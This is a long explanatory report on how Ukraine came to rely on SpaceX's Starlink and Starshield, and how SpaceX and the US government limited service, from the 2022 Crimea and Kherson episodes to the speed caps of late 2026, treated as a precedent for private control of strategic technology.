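# Starlink in Ukraine as a precedent for private control of strategic technology

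## How did Ukraine come to depend on Starlink, and what can SpaceX switch off?

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's American rocket and satellite company. Customers connect through a terminal (a dish and router) that exchanges signals with thousands of satellites in low orbit. SpaceX switched the service on in Ukraine in the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainian hospitals, ministries and army units have relied on it since. SpaceX can limit that service at any moment. Musk refused to extend coverage near Crimea in September 2022, and Ukrainian drone pilots ran into new limits in October and November 2026. The case now comes up in arguments about AI because governments and armies have begun to rely on AI models that private companies run and can change or withdraw.

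### The first days of the war

Ukraine's armed forces entered the war relying on another American satellite company, Viasat, for command and control. Russian government hackers attacked Viasat on 24 February 2022, an hour before the invasion, and Ukraine's military immediately lost much of its communications, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022).

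Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the intruders exploited a misconfigured VPN appliance, a gateway for remote access, and reached the part of the network from which technicians manage customers' equipment. From there they sent valid management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, leaving them unable to connect. Most of the modems active in Ukraine went offline, along with many more across Europe.

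Viasat maintains that the attack hit only a consumer section of the network and spared the government users Viasat managed directly. The UK government's May 2022 statement, *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*, nevertheless identifies the Ukrainian military as the probable main target. Both accounts could be right if army units used ordinary modems from Viasat's distributors, but neither establishes whether they did.

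On Saturday 26 February Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister and minister for digital transformation, asked Musk on Twitter to provide Starlink. Musk replied within a day that the service was active and more terminals were on their way. By Monday evening Fedorov had posted a photograph of an army truck apparently full of terminals (Barrett, 2022, *Elon Musk's Starlink satellite dishes arrive in Ukraine*). SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, later said the company had been negotiating its entry into Ukraine for about six weeks and was waiting for formal approval when the invasion began. The company's leaders took Fedorov's tweet as that approval.

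Starlink is hard to jam. Its beams are narrow, so a jammer has to aim precisely at a small antenna, usually from close by. The dish can also steer towards another satellite in view, away from the interference, and its software rejects signals that lack the right encryption. But Barrett quotes an early warning from John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that Russia could locate a dish by its upward signal and aim missiles at it.

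These defences work against outsiders. For *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule*, an investigation in The New Yorker, Farrow (2023) spoke to three people who had helped bring Starlink to Ukraine. They admitted that they had at first overlooked how much control Musk would personally have. "Nobody thought about it back then," one of them said.

### From 5,000 terminals to 50,000

The first large delivery went through USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency. USAID had bought 1,508 of the 5,175 terminals brought in by April 2022, and SpaceX had donated the other 3,667, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *USAID Did Not Fully Mitigate the Risk of Misuse* (2025). By August 2022 Ukraine had more than 20,000. Fortune (2022) reported that Fedorov announced a deal for over 10,000 more in December. By April 2025 he put the total at more than 50,000, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine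 receives another 5,000 Starlink terminals from Poland* (2025).

That last figure is the number of terminals received. Fewer are in use because the war destroys them. The army estimated losses of about 500 a month in mid-2022. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* gives an estimate of about 30,000 in use in early 2026.

Starlink had many civilian users, including 590 hospitals and clinics that Ukraine's health ministry counted in March 2023. The army also adopted it almost immediately and had deployed some 4,000 terminals by July 2022. Troops used them to fly drones and to communicate where Russian attacks had destroyed the mobile network. Starlink also carried the drones' video to artillery crews, who could then see where their shells were landing and correct their fire. A Ukrainian signals soldier described Starlink to Farrow as "the essential backbone of communication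 on the battlefield".

Starshield is SpaceX's satellite service for governments and armed forces, built on Starlink technology. Cook (2026) reported in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, for Newsweek, that Ukrainian drone pilots use Starshield to ram Russian attack drones and to strike targets up to 125 miles from the front line, while most of the Ukrainian forces' communications and data run over ordinary Starlink.

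Alternatives to Starlink existed, but at nothing like the scale on which Ukraine was using it. In March 2022 USAID's contractor concluded that SpaceX was the only company in the world able to provide internet from low orbit in Ukraine. That October a Pentagon spokeswoman said other satellite companies could help, but she didn't name any. By April 2025 the European operator Eutelsat had fewer than a thousand terminals connecting users in Ukraine, Reuters reported in *Germany funds Eutelsat internet in Ukraine as Musk tensions rise*.

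### Who paid

Musk got most of the public credit for Ukraine's Starlink terminals, but governments and other donors helped pay for most of them. They had paid in full or in part for about 85% of the roughly 20,000 terminals in Ukraine by October 2022, according to SpaceX's own breakdown, which CNN's Marquardt published that month in *Musk's SpaceX says it can no longer pay for critical satellite services*. Poland had covered almost 9,000 and the United States almost 1,700, and the rest of the money came from Britain, charities and crowdfunding, among other sources. Poland's total had grown to 29,500 terminals by April 2025.

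The monthly service costs far more than the dishes, and SpaceX said it had covered about 70% of that service cost. The value of this contribution depends on which price is used. SpaceX priced its most advanced service at $4,500 a month per terminal and said it had offered that level to every terminal in Ukraine. Most terminals were signed up for a $500 service, and an ordinary Ukrainian subscriber paid $60. Service for 20,000 terminals would total $1.2 million a month at the $60 rate and $90 million at the $4,500 rate.

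### The funding dispute of September and October 2022

In July 2022 General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the commander of Ukraine's armed forces, wrote to Musk asking for 6,200 more terminals, plus 500 a month to replace losses. SpaceX told him to take the request to the US Department of Defense. On 8 September the company's director of government sales told the Pentagon in a letter that SpaceX could not go on donating terminals, or pay for the existing ones indefinitely. The company wanted the Pentagon to take over the bill, which was $124 million for the rest of 2022 and, by SpaceX's estimate, close to $400 million over the next 12 months.

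Farrow's sources in the Pentagon took this as an ultimatum that SpaceX would cut off access unless it was paid. The published sentence from the letter is milder. Still, SpaceX had few obligations that the officials could enforce. The terminals that USAID bought had come with three months of service, and SpaceX had simply continued the service after that. "It wasn't like we could hold him in breach of contract or something," a senior defence official told Farrow.

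In October, just after Ukrainian units lost their connections along the front, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's under-secretary for policy, urgently telephoned Musk. Kahl thanked him, acknowledged his costs and asked for a few weeks to work out a contract. Musk said he was uneasy about seeing his technology used for war, and volunteered that he had spoken with Vladimir Putin (he later denied having discussed Ukraine with Putin). Kahl inferred that Musk wanted to placate Russia. After fifteen minutes, Musk agreed to wait.

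On 14 October, the day after CNN published the letter, Musk called it unreasonable to expect SpaceX to keep paying and put its losses at nearly $20 million a month, as Fortune (2022) reported. A day later, under heavy criticism, he backed down and said "we'll just keep funding Ukraine govt for free". Shotwell told Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, that she was furious because the Pentagon had been about to pay SpaceX $145 million. European governments found more money by December, and the Pentagon signed its own contract in June 2023.

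Washington might have been able to compel SpaceX to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private companies' production for national defence. At a Pentagon briefing on 14 October, a Financial Times reporter asked whether officials had considered using the Act to pay for Starlink or some other system. Sabrina Singh, the deputy press secretary, said she was not aware that anyone had looked at it. Her answer is weak evidence of what officials were discussing, since in the same briefing she would not confirm that SpaceX's letter had arrived. But it fits Farrow's account, in which a senior official deals with Musk by thanking him and asking for time. Ukraine, whose soldiers were using the terminals, had no equivalent power over SpaceX.

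### How SpaceX can limit the service

A terminal works only if SpaceX's network accepts it. The company can also see much of what its customers are doing. Musk told Kahl that he was looking at a map of Starlink activity on his laptop and could see "the entire war unfolding". USAID, defending itself against its inspectors, wrote that SpaceX had kept "sole access control, monitoring and enforcement authority" over the terminals. SpaceX can exercise that authority in several ways, some much less targeted than others.

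The terms of use for the terminals that USAID bought legally prohibited operating them in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk, but did not prevent this on their own. USAID's contractor left the restriction out of the transfer papers, and the Ukrainian agency that received the terminals sent 43 of them to the two regions between May and August 2022. Inspectors later found that nearly half of the active USAID-delivered terminals were in territories that Russia fully or partly occupied.

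SpaceX enforces this kind of rule with a geofence, a boundary set in software outside which terminals get no service. "We crossed this border and the Starlink stopped working," the signals soldier told Farrow. SpaceX has to move the boundary when the front moves, and one of Marquardt's sources said that Ukraine had to ask for service each time it liberated an area. A geofence distinguishes terminals only by location, so it cuts off a Ukrainian unit that has advanced past the boundary as well as any Russians using captured dishes there.

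A whitelist is a register of approved terminals, and SpaceX refuses service to all others in the area. Ukraine asked for one in early 2026, when Russian forces were fitting Starlink to attack drones. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror* presents it as the only technical solution, on the grounds that such drones fly low, resist electronic jamming and take live commands over long distances. Owners had to submit the kit number from the box, the dish's own identifier and their account number, according to the ministry's *Countering russian drones*. The Ukrainian side vetted the users, and on 5 February SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals. Russian units' communications deteriorated, while the great majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute.

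SpaceX introduced a speed cap as a stopgap before the whitelist was ready, disconnecting terminals that moved faster than a set limit. The Record and the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* both give the limit as 75 km/h, a figure from the same Ukrainian military outlet, while Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) gives 90 km/h. In all three accounts, a drone that exceeds the limit loses its connection, and its operator can no longer steer it.

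In October 2026 Ukrainian pilots themselves ran into a Starlink speed cap, set at 160 km/h. NV's *What SpaceX speed curbs mean for Ukrainian middle strikes* (2026) reports that soldiers in fixed positions noticed no change, and neither did pilots of small quadcopters, which do not use satellites. But crews flying longer-range strike drones, which have to accelerate hard after launch, could not launch them or guide them to the target. Interceptor drones lost their connection before they could catch Russia's jet-powered drones.

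Finally, SpaceX can suspend individual terminals. USAID's inspectors recommended that Ukraine's communications agency identify terminals at high risk of theft or misuse and have SpaceX end their service. USAID agreed in part. It would raise the matter only for those of the 1,508 terminals it had paid for that were being used in breach of SpaceX's user agreement.

### Control after delivery

A tank or a missile is a different kind of purchase. The buyer holds it outright. A supplier who falls out with the buyer can withhold spare parts, ammunition or the next shipment, which hurts over weeks and months, but it cannot reach into the field and stop the engine. (Weapons that depend on the maker's software or targeting data fall somewhere in between.)

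Ukraine owned its Starlink dishes. USAID stressed that title, and with it legal responsibility, had passed to the Ukrainian government. But Ukraine did not own the network, and the dishes are useless without it. Control after delivery is a supplier's continuing power to limit, change or end a service that the customer already uses.

Paying for Starlink does not give a customer SpaceX's power to switch it off. The Ukrainian defence expert Oleh Katkov pointed out to NV that European governments had bought many of the army's subscriptions, and called this "a very solid lever of influence". Those governments may well have influence, but they would have to use it to persuade SpaceX, and a crew with a drone already in the air cannot wait for that.

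Parties other than the supplier can also use its controls. The hackers who attacked Viasat reached tens of thousands of modems through the operator's own management commands. A government with legal authority over a supplier can order the company to use its controls.

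## What happened near Crimea and Kherson in September 2022?

On the night of 16–17 September 2022, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, tried to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol, a port in occupied Crimea. Its operators used Starlink to steer small unmanned boats full of explosives. The boats lost their connection about 70 km from the target, and Musk refused Ukraine's request for coverage, as he has acknowledged. About two weeks later, according to a July 2025 Reuters investigation that SpaceX disputes, he ordered the company to cut coverage in areas the Ukrainian army was trying to retake.

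### The attack on Sevastopol

Some of the boats sank or blew up on the way, but five got close to Sevastopol, each carrying 108 kg of TNT. In *First surface vessel attack on Crimea failed as Musk turned off connection*, Mazurenko (2024) reports participants' recollections that the boats were closing in on a Russian frigate, the Admiral Makarov, when the connection dropped. One participant said, "Elon Musk switched off Starlink."

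Shuster (2026) interviewed Ivan Lukashevych, the SBU general who led the mission, for *Elon Musk Moves Against the Russians in Ukraine*. Lukashevych watched from a command post five storeys under Kyiv, with Fedorov beside him. The boats had been at sea for about seven hours when the first one rounded the western tip of Crimea and disappeared from the screens. Lukashevych thought it might have a fault, so he sent two more boats to the same spot. They disappeared too, "as soon as they crossed a certain line".

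Fedorov called his contacts at SpaceX and got no clear answer. He also texted Musk, "We made the sea drones ourselves, they can destroy any cruiser or submarine," according to Isaacson's biography of Musk, which first made the exchange public. Musk replied that he admired the design but would not turn on coverage because Ukraine "is now going too far and inviting strategic defeat", according to CNN's *'How am I in this war?'*, which cites the book.

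The Ukrainians also appealed to Washington. Someone who was in the bunker told Ukrainska Pravda, which published Mazurenko's report, that the Americans said SpaceX was a private company and they could not pressure it. Yet Shuster reports that the SBU had planned the operation with the US military.

Musk's stated reason was fear of nuclear war. He was texting Isaacson that evening, and Kennedy's *Isaacson's screw-up over Crimea will hurt his book* quotes the passage Isaacson based on their exchange. Musk saw "a non-trivial possibility" that the attack would lead to a nuclear war, with Starlink partly responsible. He had just spoken to the Russian ambassador to the United States, who told him that Russia would answer an attack on Crimea with nuclear weapons.

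Musk gave much the same reason to Ian Bremmer, head of the consultancy Eurasia Group, later that month. Bremmer told his subscribers in October 2022 that Musk had refused to activate Starlink in Crimea "given the potential for escalation", as the Institute of Mass Information reported at the time. Musk responded that nobody should trust Bremmer, but confirmed the refusal eleven months later.

Like Musk, some senior US officials worried that Russia would carry out its nuclear threats. But Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine hit the same fleet six weeks later, on 29 October, and damaged the Admiral Makarov. Euromaidan Press reports in *UP: Elon Musk indeed thwarted Ukrainian attack on Crimea* that the SBU later gave its boats several independent communication channels. Lukashevych told Shuster that by early 2023 his agency had also hacked the positioning system in its Starlink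 terminals so that Musk could not shut them off at will.

### Isaacson's account and its corrections

The public learned of the episode mainly through an inaccurate account. On 7 September 2023, five days before the biography came out, the Washington Post published an extract in which Isaacson wrote that Musk "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" within 100 km of the Crimean coast, and that the boats then "lost connectivity and washed ashore harmlessly". Musk denied it the same day, and Isaacson and the Post revised the story over the weekend. *Elon Musk's biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct* (Hetzner, 2023) dates most of the changes, and Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military's Access* reproduces the Post's wording before and after.

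| September 2023 | Account | Coverage near Crimea | What Musk did that night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | Isaacson, extract in the Post | On until the attack | Had it turned off |
| 7th | Musk on X | "Not activated" | Refused an emergency request |
| 8th | Isaacson, first post on X | Not enabled, though the Ukrainians thought it was | Refused to enable it |
| 9th | Isaacson, second post on X | Already subject to a policy against use in an attack on Crimea | Reaffirmed the policy |
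| 10th | The Post's correction | "Already disabled ('geofenced')" within 100 km of the coast | Refused to activate it |

Isaacson explained the error in a television interview, which Fox News' *'Elon Musk' author clarifies claim on Ukraine strike* quotes. Musk had told him that night, "we're not enabling it", and Isaacson took this to mean that Musk had just shut the service off. The misunderstanding is plausible, but the corrected account also came from Musk: "He now says that the policy had been implemented earlier," Isaacson wrote in his second post. The Post based its correction on what Isaacson had learned, so neither correction independently confirms Musk's version.

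The correction removed one serious charge, that Musk had sabotaged an attack in progress by cutting a connection the boats were using. In the corrected account, Ukraine's wartime government still asked for coverage for a military operation, and Musk, the owner of a private company, refused because he disagreed with the operation. Isaacson told Fox that "it's the same point" either way, and Kennedy thought the correction made little difference to the case against Musk. Hetzner gave it more weight, because in the corrected version Kyiv was asking for a change in the rules.

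Hetzner has a point that cutting off a service while people's operations depend on it is worse than declining to extend it somewhere new. But the SBU believed it already had coverage and learned that it didn't only during the attack, when it lost three of its five boats. If SpaceX did have a standing policy on Crimea, it had not told the people planning the attack.

Officials in Kyiv and Washington kept objecting after Musk's denial. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to President Zelensky, blamed Musk for civilian deaths from missiles that the surviving ships later fired. US Senator Jack Reed objected to leaving national security decisions to Musk or any other private citizen, Fortune (2023) reported. Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Elizabeth Warren planned to ask the Pentagon why Musk, rather than a government official, was deciding when Ukraine could use Starlink.

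### Had there ever been coverage off Crimea?

Musk first replied that "SpaceX did not deactivate anything." The Post's correction doesn't quite agree with him. In it, the Post wrote that Musk had "already disabled" coverage, which sounds as if coverage once existed. In the passage it added to the article, the Post wrote instead that he "decided not to enable" coverage. The editors may have meant the same thing by both phrases, but a reader can't tell from them whether SpaceX ever served those waters.

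Lukashevych's account is the best evidence that SpaceX turned off coverage. He told Shuster that, before the attack, two undercover SBU agents took a Starlink terminal aboard a commercial ship from Constanta in Romania to Poti in Georgia, a route that passes Crimea. They checked the connection along the way and "it worked perfectly". If his account is accurate, SpaceX turned something off between the test and the attack, contrary to what Musk says.

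Shuster, however, doesn't give the test's date or the ship's distance from the shore, and a ship more than 100 km out would have had a good connection even with the geofence in place. Lukashevych was also speaking more than three years later about the failure of his own operation, and he is angry with Musk, who he says "saved the Russian fleet".

The corrected version is also hard to reconcile with the reported distances. Sevastopol is on the coast, so a boat 70 km from the harbour is no more than 70 km from Crimea. Boats still connected at that point were at least 30 km inside the 100 km zone where, according to the Post, there was no connection. The 100 km figure may be approximate, or the participants may be misremembering how close they got. SpaceX may also have drawn or moved the boundary while the boats were on their way.

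Lukashevych concluded from the loss of the second and third boats that someone had turned them off. But a geofence would also make boats fail one after another at the same line, and from the failures alone, people in Kyiv could not have told whether SpaceX had drawn it that evening or months before.

Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence (a separate agency from the SBU), was more cautious. In September 2023 he confirmed that Starlink "did not work for a certain period of time near Crimea" and that the Ukrainians had realised there was "simply no coverage there", ABC 17 News reported. "A certain period" suggests it worked at other times, but he wouldn't elaborate. He also doubted that Musk had pressed "some mythical buttons" to stop the attack, according to Obozrevatel's *The entire front line depends on it* (2023).

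All this leaves a boundary that existed by the time the boats reached it and no reliable date for when SpaceX put it there.

### The sanctions argument

On 12 September 2023 Musk gave a new reason for the lack of coverage. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk says he didn't turn on Starlink near Crimea* reports that he told the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles, that US sanctions included Crimea and that SpaceX needed the government's express permission to switch on service there. He said Ukraine had given no warning and then made urgent calls in the middle of the night. In The Daily Beast's fuller version of his remarks, he said the region "was actually turned off" and sanctions were "originally" the reason. Espreso's *Violation of U.S. sanctions* reports that Musk wrote in a later post on X that agreeing to the request would have been a crime.

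Sanctions could well explain why SpaceX originally left Crimea out of its coverage. A company that activates service across a whole country in a few days has good reason to exclude a territory under American sanctions, even if it hasn't considered sea drones. It is less clear whether the law required the exclusion. Snopes asked the US Treasury whether sanctions would have prohibited the service but had received no reply when it published.

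The sanctions argument is weaker as an explanation of why Musk refused. By Isaacson's account, Musk talked about nuclear war that night and told Fedorov that Ukraine was going too far. He also talked to Bremmer about escalation. On 7 September 2023 he replied publicly that "if I had agreed" SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war, which suggests that the law allowed him to agree. He cited sanctions only five days later, under heavy criticism. Both reasons could have been true, but the one he gave at the time was his own judgement of the attack.

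At the same conference Musk said he would have turned Starlink on if the US president had directed him to, but no directive came. The Ukrainians remember the Americans saying they couldn't press a private company. That doesn't fit easily with Musk's account, though he was describing a formal order from the president and the Ukrainians seem to have been asking for informal pressure on him.

### The shutdown over Kherson

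Ukrainian troops were advancing in the south and east that autumn when many of them lost Starlink. A senior Ukrainian official described a "catastrophic" loss of communication to the Financial Times, whose 7 October 2022 story Obshchaya Gazeta republished as *Ukrainian forces report Starlink outages during push against Russia*. The outages were worst around Kherson and Zaporizhzhia and occurred as soldiers moved past the front line into territory Russia had held. The signals soldier who spoke to Farrow remembered that commanders had to drive to the battlefield to get within radio range of their units.

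At the time, nobody outside SpaceX knew what had caused the failures. Roman Sinicyn, whose charity donated terminals to the army, was sure the company was trying to keep Russian forces from using the service. Western officials thought Russian jamming could explain some of the failures. Two Ukrainian military sources said their terminals were working normally in newly liberated areas, including part of the Kherson region.

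A Financial Times follow-up, *Starlink system being used in Ukraine*, reports that terminals that were not working on Friday 7 October were working again by Sunday morning, and that service began improving within hours of the newspaper's first story. A Ukrainian official said, "If it's jamming this cannot be changed so quickly."

These reports are consistent with a fairly innocent explanation, which is that the troops had advanced beyond the geofenced area where Starlink worked and nobody had cut off their service. Mind.ua's *Musk refused to turn on Starlink satellite Internet in Crimea* relays an account in which Starlink worked only in Ukrainian-held territory, the army ran into trouble as it liberated Kherson, and Musk responded quickly when the Ukrainians contacted him.

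Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk had instructed a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson (*Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory*, The Asian Age, 2025). "We have to do this," Nicolls told colleagues, according to one of the three. Staff complied, and at least a hundred terminals went dark on the company's internal map. The order also covered other areas Russia had seized, including parts of Donetsk.

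A Ukrainian military official, an adviser to the armed forces and two others who lost their connections at the front told Reuters that surveillance drones went dark and long-range artillery units struggled to hit their targets. The official and the adviser said the blackout stopped Ukrainian troops from surrounding a Russian position at Beryslav, a town east of Kherson city, and the official said the encirclement "stalled entirely."

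SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error or answer a long list of questions. Musk and Nicolls did not respond. Four months earlier, Musk had written on X, "We would never do such a thing."

Reuters could not establish what prompted the order, exactly when Musk gave it or how long the outage lasted. One of the three people dated it to 30 September 2022, and the other two remembered only that it was around then. All three believed Musk gave the order because he feared Ukrainian advances could provoke a nuclear attack, which would match his reasoning about Crimea.

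Even so, the evidence for an active shutdown is much stronger at Kherson than in Crimea. Isaacson withdrew his report that Musk had ordered coverage cut during the Sevastopol attack. Ukrainians who took part in the attack still say that Musk switched it off, but none of them describes an order from inside SpaceX. Three people describe the order at Kherson, and one quotes the engineer who passed it on. Their account also fits what soldiers and officials told the Financial Times within days of the event, long before anyone outside the company had heard of an order. If both reports concern the same outage, it lasted about nine days in some places.

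An outdated geofence may still explain the outages. Ukrainian units would have lost service as they entered Russian-held areas whether the geofence was out of date or Musk had ordered service cut there. Reuters's unnamed sources say that working terminals were cut off on Musk's instruction, which an outdated geofence would not explain. A dated log from SpaceX's network could settle the matter, but SpaceX has not released one.

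The shutdown protected the Russian position only temporarily, as Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson. A failed encirclement can still hurt the attacker, because the troops who escape can fight elsewhere, but it would be hard to show that this one changed the course of the war.

During the outage, Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon to find out what was wrong. Five people familiar with the incident told Reuters that the officials got few explanations.

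## Did government contracts take control away from SpaceX?

Government contracts did not take control away from SpaceX in any way that Ukraine could rely on. The Pentagon began paying for Starlink service in Ukraine in 2023, and Musk said the US government would own and control Starshield, the military version. That gave Washington more say over the service, but SpaceX still ran the network. When a speed cap affected Ukraine's Starshield drones in October 2026, Musk, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, all denied ordering it.

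### From drone limits to a Pentagon contract

The first change after the 2022 outages was a new restriction. At a conference in Washington in February 2023, Shotwell said Starlink was "never intended to be weaponized" and that SpaceX had acted to limit Ukraine's ability to control drones with it. She would not describe the measures beyond saying there were "things that we can do, and have done". She did not object to soldiers using Starlink to communicate, but this distinction is hard to apply, because a connection that carries a drone's video to an artillery crew is both communication and part of an attack.

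The Pentagon's June 2023 contract addressed a different weakness. SpaceX had been supplying Ukraine under few enforceable obligations. The Pentagon kept the terms secret for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell what SpaceX promised about continuity of service or advance notice of changes.

Starshield was supposed to settle whether SpaceX or the government decides how the technology is used. Isaacson wrote in his biography of Musk that SpaceX sold or licensed Starshield to the US military and other agencies, which let the government determine how to use it in Ukraine and elsewhere. Musk said in September 2023 that Starlink should be a civilian network, while the government would own Starshield and the military would control it.

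The name Starshield covers both dedicated satellites and a service that runs on the ordinary Starlink constellation. The Pentagon has bought dedicated satellites, including a spy constellation for the National Reconnaissance Office, according to the Reuters report *Exclusive-Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026). But it only subscribes to the service, which Ukraine's drones connect to through Starlink terminals. Under the US Space Force's first Starshield contract, worth up to $70 million, SpaceX supplied the terminals and managed the network. *What is Starshield?* (Jones, 2026) describes SpaceX as building and operating both networks.

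### The minerals talks and the whitelist

In February 2025 Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing Kyiv for a deal on its critical minerals. Musk called the report false, and Ukraine kept its access.

Still, the Pentagon's contract would have done little to protect Ukraine from such a threat. Ukraine could not enforce a contract between the Pentagon and SpaceX, and the Pentagon is part of the government whose negotiators were reportedly making the threat. The contract made it harder, at least on paper, for Musk to stop the service on his own, but it did not prevent Washington from asking him to stop it.

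A year later, in February 2026, SpaceX used its control to help Ukraine. At Kyiv's request, it cut off Russian forces' terminals with a whitelist. Ukrainian officials vetted the users, which gave them far more influence than they had had near Crimea. But they could not enforce the list themselves, and SpaceX's cooperation did not commit it to cooperating again.

### The speed cap of October 2026

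SpaceX first limited some services in Ukraine on 13 October, without warning, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Elon Musk ordered the Starlink restrictions that disabled Ukrainian drones*. Serhii Beskrestnov, a communications and electronic warfare specialist who advises Zelensky, made the problem public the next day. Ukrainian officials said that military-grade terminals had stopped working on fast-moving objects. By 15 October the terminals worked in motion again, but only up to about 160 km/h.

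Mukhina (2026) reports in *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the US government* that ordinary Starlink on drones already had a speed cap of about 160 km/h. Crews that needed to fly faster had to use Starshield. The new limit therefore removed the advantage that mattered most to them. Cook reported that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could now fly at only half their previous speed.

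Commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes a post in which Beskrestnov wrote that the decision "cannot be a coincidence" and was connected to the political situation. But Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said the changes had affected military operations only briefly and had a greater impact on civilians. This is plausible, since a strike crew can often postpone its mission, while an interceptor crew has to launch when Russian drones arrive.

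### Who ordered the cap?

Musk answered on 14 October that the US government owned and controlled Starshield systems, so any limits on speed or usage were up to the US military or the president.

The next day Banco and Slattery reported that the order had come from inside the White House, citing two US officials and a Western official briefed on the matter. The officials said Pentagon leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed, but did not say who in the White House had made the decision or who was responsible for carrying it out. Separately, a senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had asked the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon about the decision and was told the White House had made it.

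Washington had a motive. Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries because he blamed the strikes for high fuel prices ahead of the November midterm elections, though experts told Reuters that the war with Iran was the main cause. In Miami on 9 October, Trump's envoys told Ukrainian officials that the United States was frustrated with the strikes. American officials also threatened to withhold warnings of Russian missile launches. A speed cap would fit this pressure on Ukraine, but the timing alone can't show that the cap was part of it.

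On 20 October the Wall Street Journal reported instead that Musk had ordered the restrictions himself. The same day, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cited people familiar with the matter who said his decision had led to them.

Trump said "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" (Arhirova, 2026). Hegseth and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, denied that the administration had been involved at all. Vice President JD Vance said that Musk "runs a private corporation", but hinted that the White House had coordinated with him. Zelensky said on 18 October that the US government gave the instruction and SpaceX carried it out.

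Some of these statements are compatible. The senior US official who answered Reuters denied only that "the president" had made such a request, and the White House did not respond when asked about other officials. If an aide asked Musk to slow the service and he agreed, both Reuters and the Journal would be largely right. Musk might also have decided first and told the White House, which then informed the Pentagon. In either case, Rubio and Hegseth would be wrong, and so would Musk's claim that the matter was entirely out of his hands.

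Administration officials and Musk also each had a reason to say that the other side had made the decision. Republican lawmakers were among those calling for an investigation, and Musk sells to armed forces and governments that would not want a supplier's owner interfering in their operations.

### Trump's call and Musk's "loophole"

After the Journal named Musk, Trump called him and asked him to lift the restrictions, according to Meduza's *Trump called Elon Musk to ask him to lift restrictions* (2026), which cites the newspaper. US and Ukrainian officials said the system began working "more normally" soon afterwards. Trump would not confirm the call to reporters, but on 22 October he said, "I guess the bottom line, he put it back."

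That remark is some of the best evidence of who operated the service. If the US military had set the cap, Trump could have ordered it to lift the cap. Instead, he reportedly went to Musk, and then credited him with restoring the speed. Calling Musk may have been the quickest way to fix the problem, and the call doesn't show who had wanted the cap. But the remark is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that the government, not SpaceX, controlled the system.

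Service returned gradually. On 23 October, Beskrestnov said he had seen no sign that the restrictions were gone, only isolated cases of terminals working slightly above the limit. Zelensky announced the next day that Starlink and Starshield were back to the speeds Ukraine needed. He thanked members of Congress, the media, the State Department and Trump.

The cap did not immediately stop Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries, if that was its purpose. Trump had declared an "energy ceasefire" in October, but Kyiv never confirmed that it had agreed and resumed bombarding the refineries on 15 October, while the cap was in force, as Cook reported.

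Musk gave a new explanation on the day Zelensky announced the restoration. He wrote that Ukraine's military had violated the terms of Starlink, "a civilian commercial service", by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that "that loophole was closed last week". CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* treats this as an admission that SpaceX had slowed the service. Musk still maintained that Starshield was "a different system" and that its use was up to the government.

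Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, quotes Starlink's terms, which state that it is not designed or intended for use in "offensive or defensive weaponry". Musk is therefore right that the terms don't cover strike drones. But he described the permitted use as "civilian or defensive", and the terms make no exception for defensive weapons such as interceptors.

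Ukrainian officials disputed the accusation. Serhii Sternenko, an activist who said he had been "inside the process" at the defence ministry, called it untrue and pointed to the whitelists introduced in February (Kelty, 2026, *Elon Musk admits closing Starlink 'loophole' in rant against 'warmongers'*). He seems to mean that SpaceX had been working from a list of approved terminals for eight months and could hardly have been surprised by them.

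The loophole also doesn't explain the cap very well, because Ukrainians were complaining about Starshield, and ordinary Starlink on drones was already limited to about the same speed. SpaceX may have treated some terminals as commercial when Ukraine thought they had military service. Both sides' descriptions would then be roughly accurate, and SpaceX would be the one deciding which terminals count as government-controlled.

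### The cap returns

The restoration lasted less than three weeks. On 12 November, Zelensky said Ukraine had been recording restrictions for several days along the front line and in occupied territory, according to UNN's *Ukraine again records Starshield speed restrictions*. Zoria (2026) reported in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* that the limit was again about 160 km/h.

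This time SpaceX denied any restrictions and said a technical issue was causing the problem. "We do not believe that is the case," Zelensky told reporters.

His doubts are reasonable. Two weeks later a senior member of the Ukrainian military said the limits existed only over Russian-occupied territory (Myronyshena, 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). The officer said this was clearly "a political decision". A random fault would be unlikely to stop at the edge of occupied territory and produce the same speed limit as in October. A configuration error could do both, for example if SpaceX had left an October setting in place for some areas. But that should be easy to correct once the customer's president has complained, and the cap was still there on 27 November.

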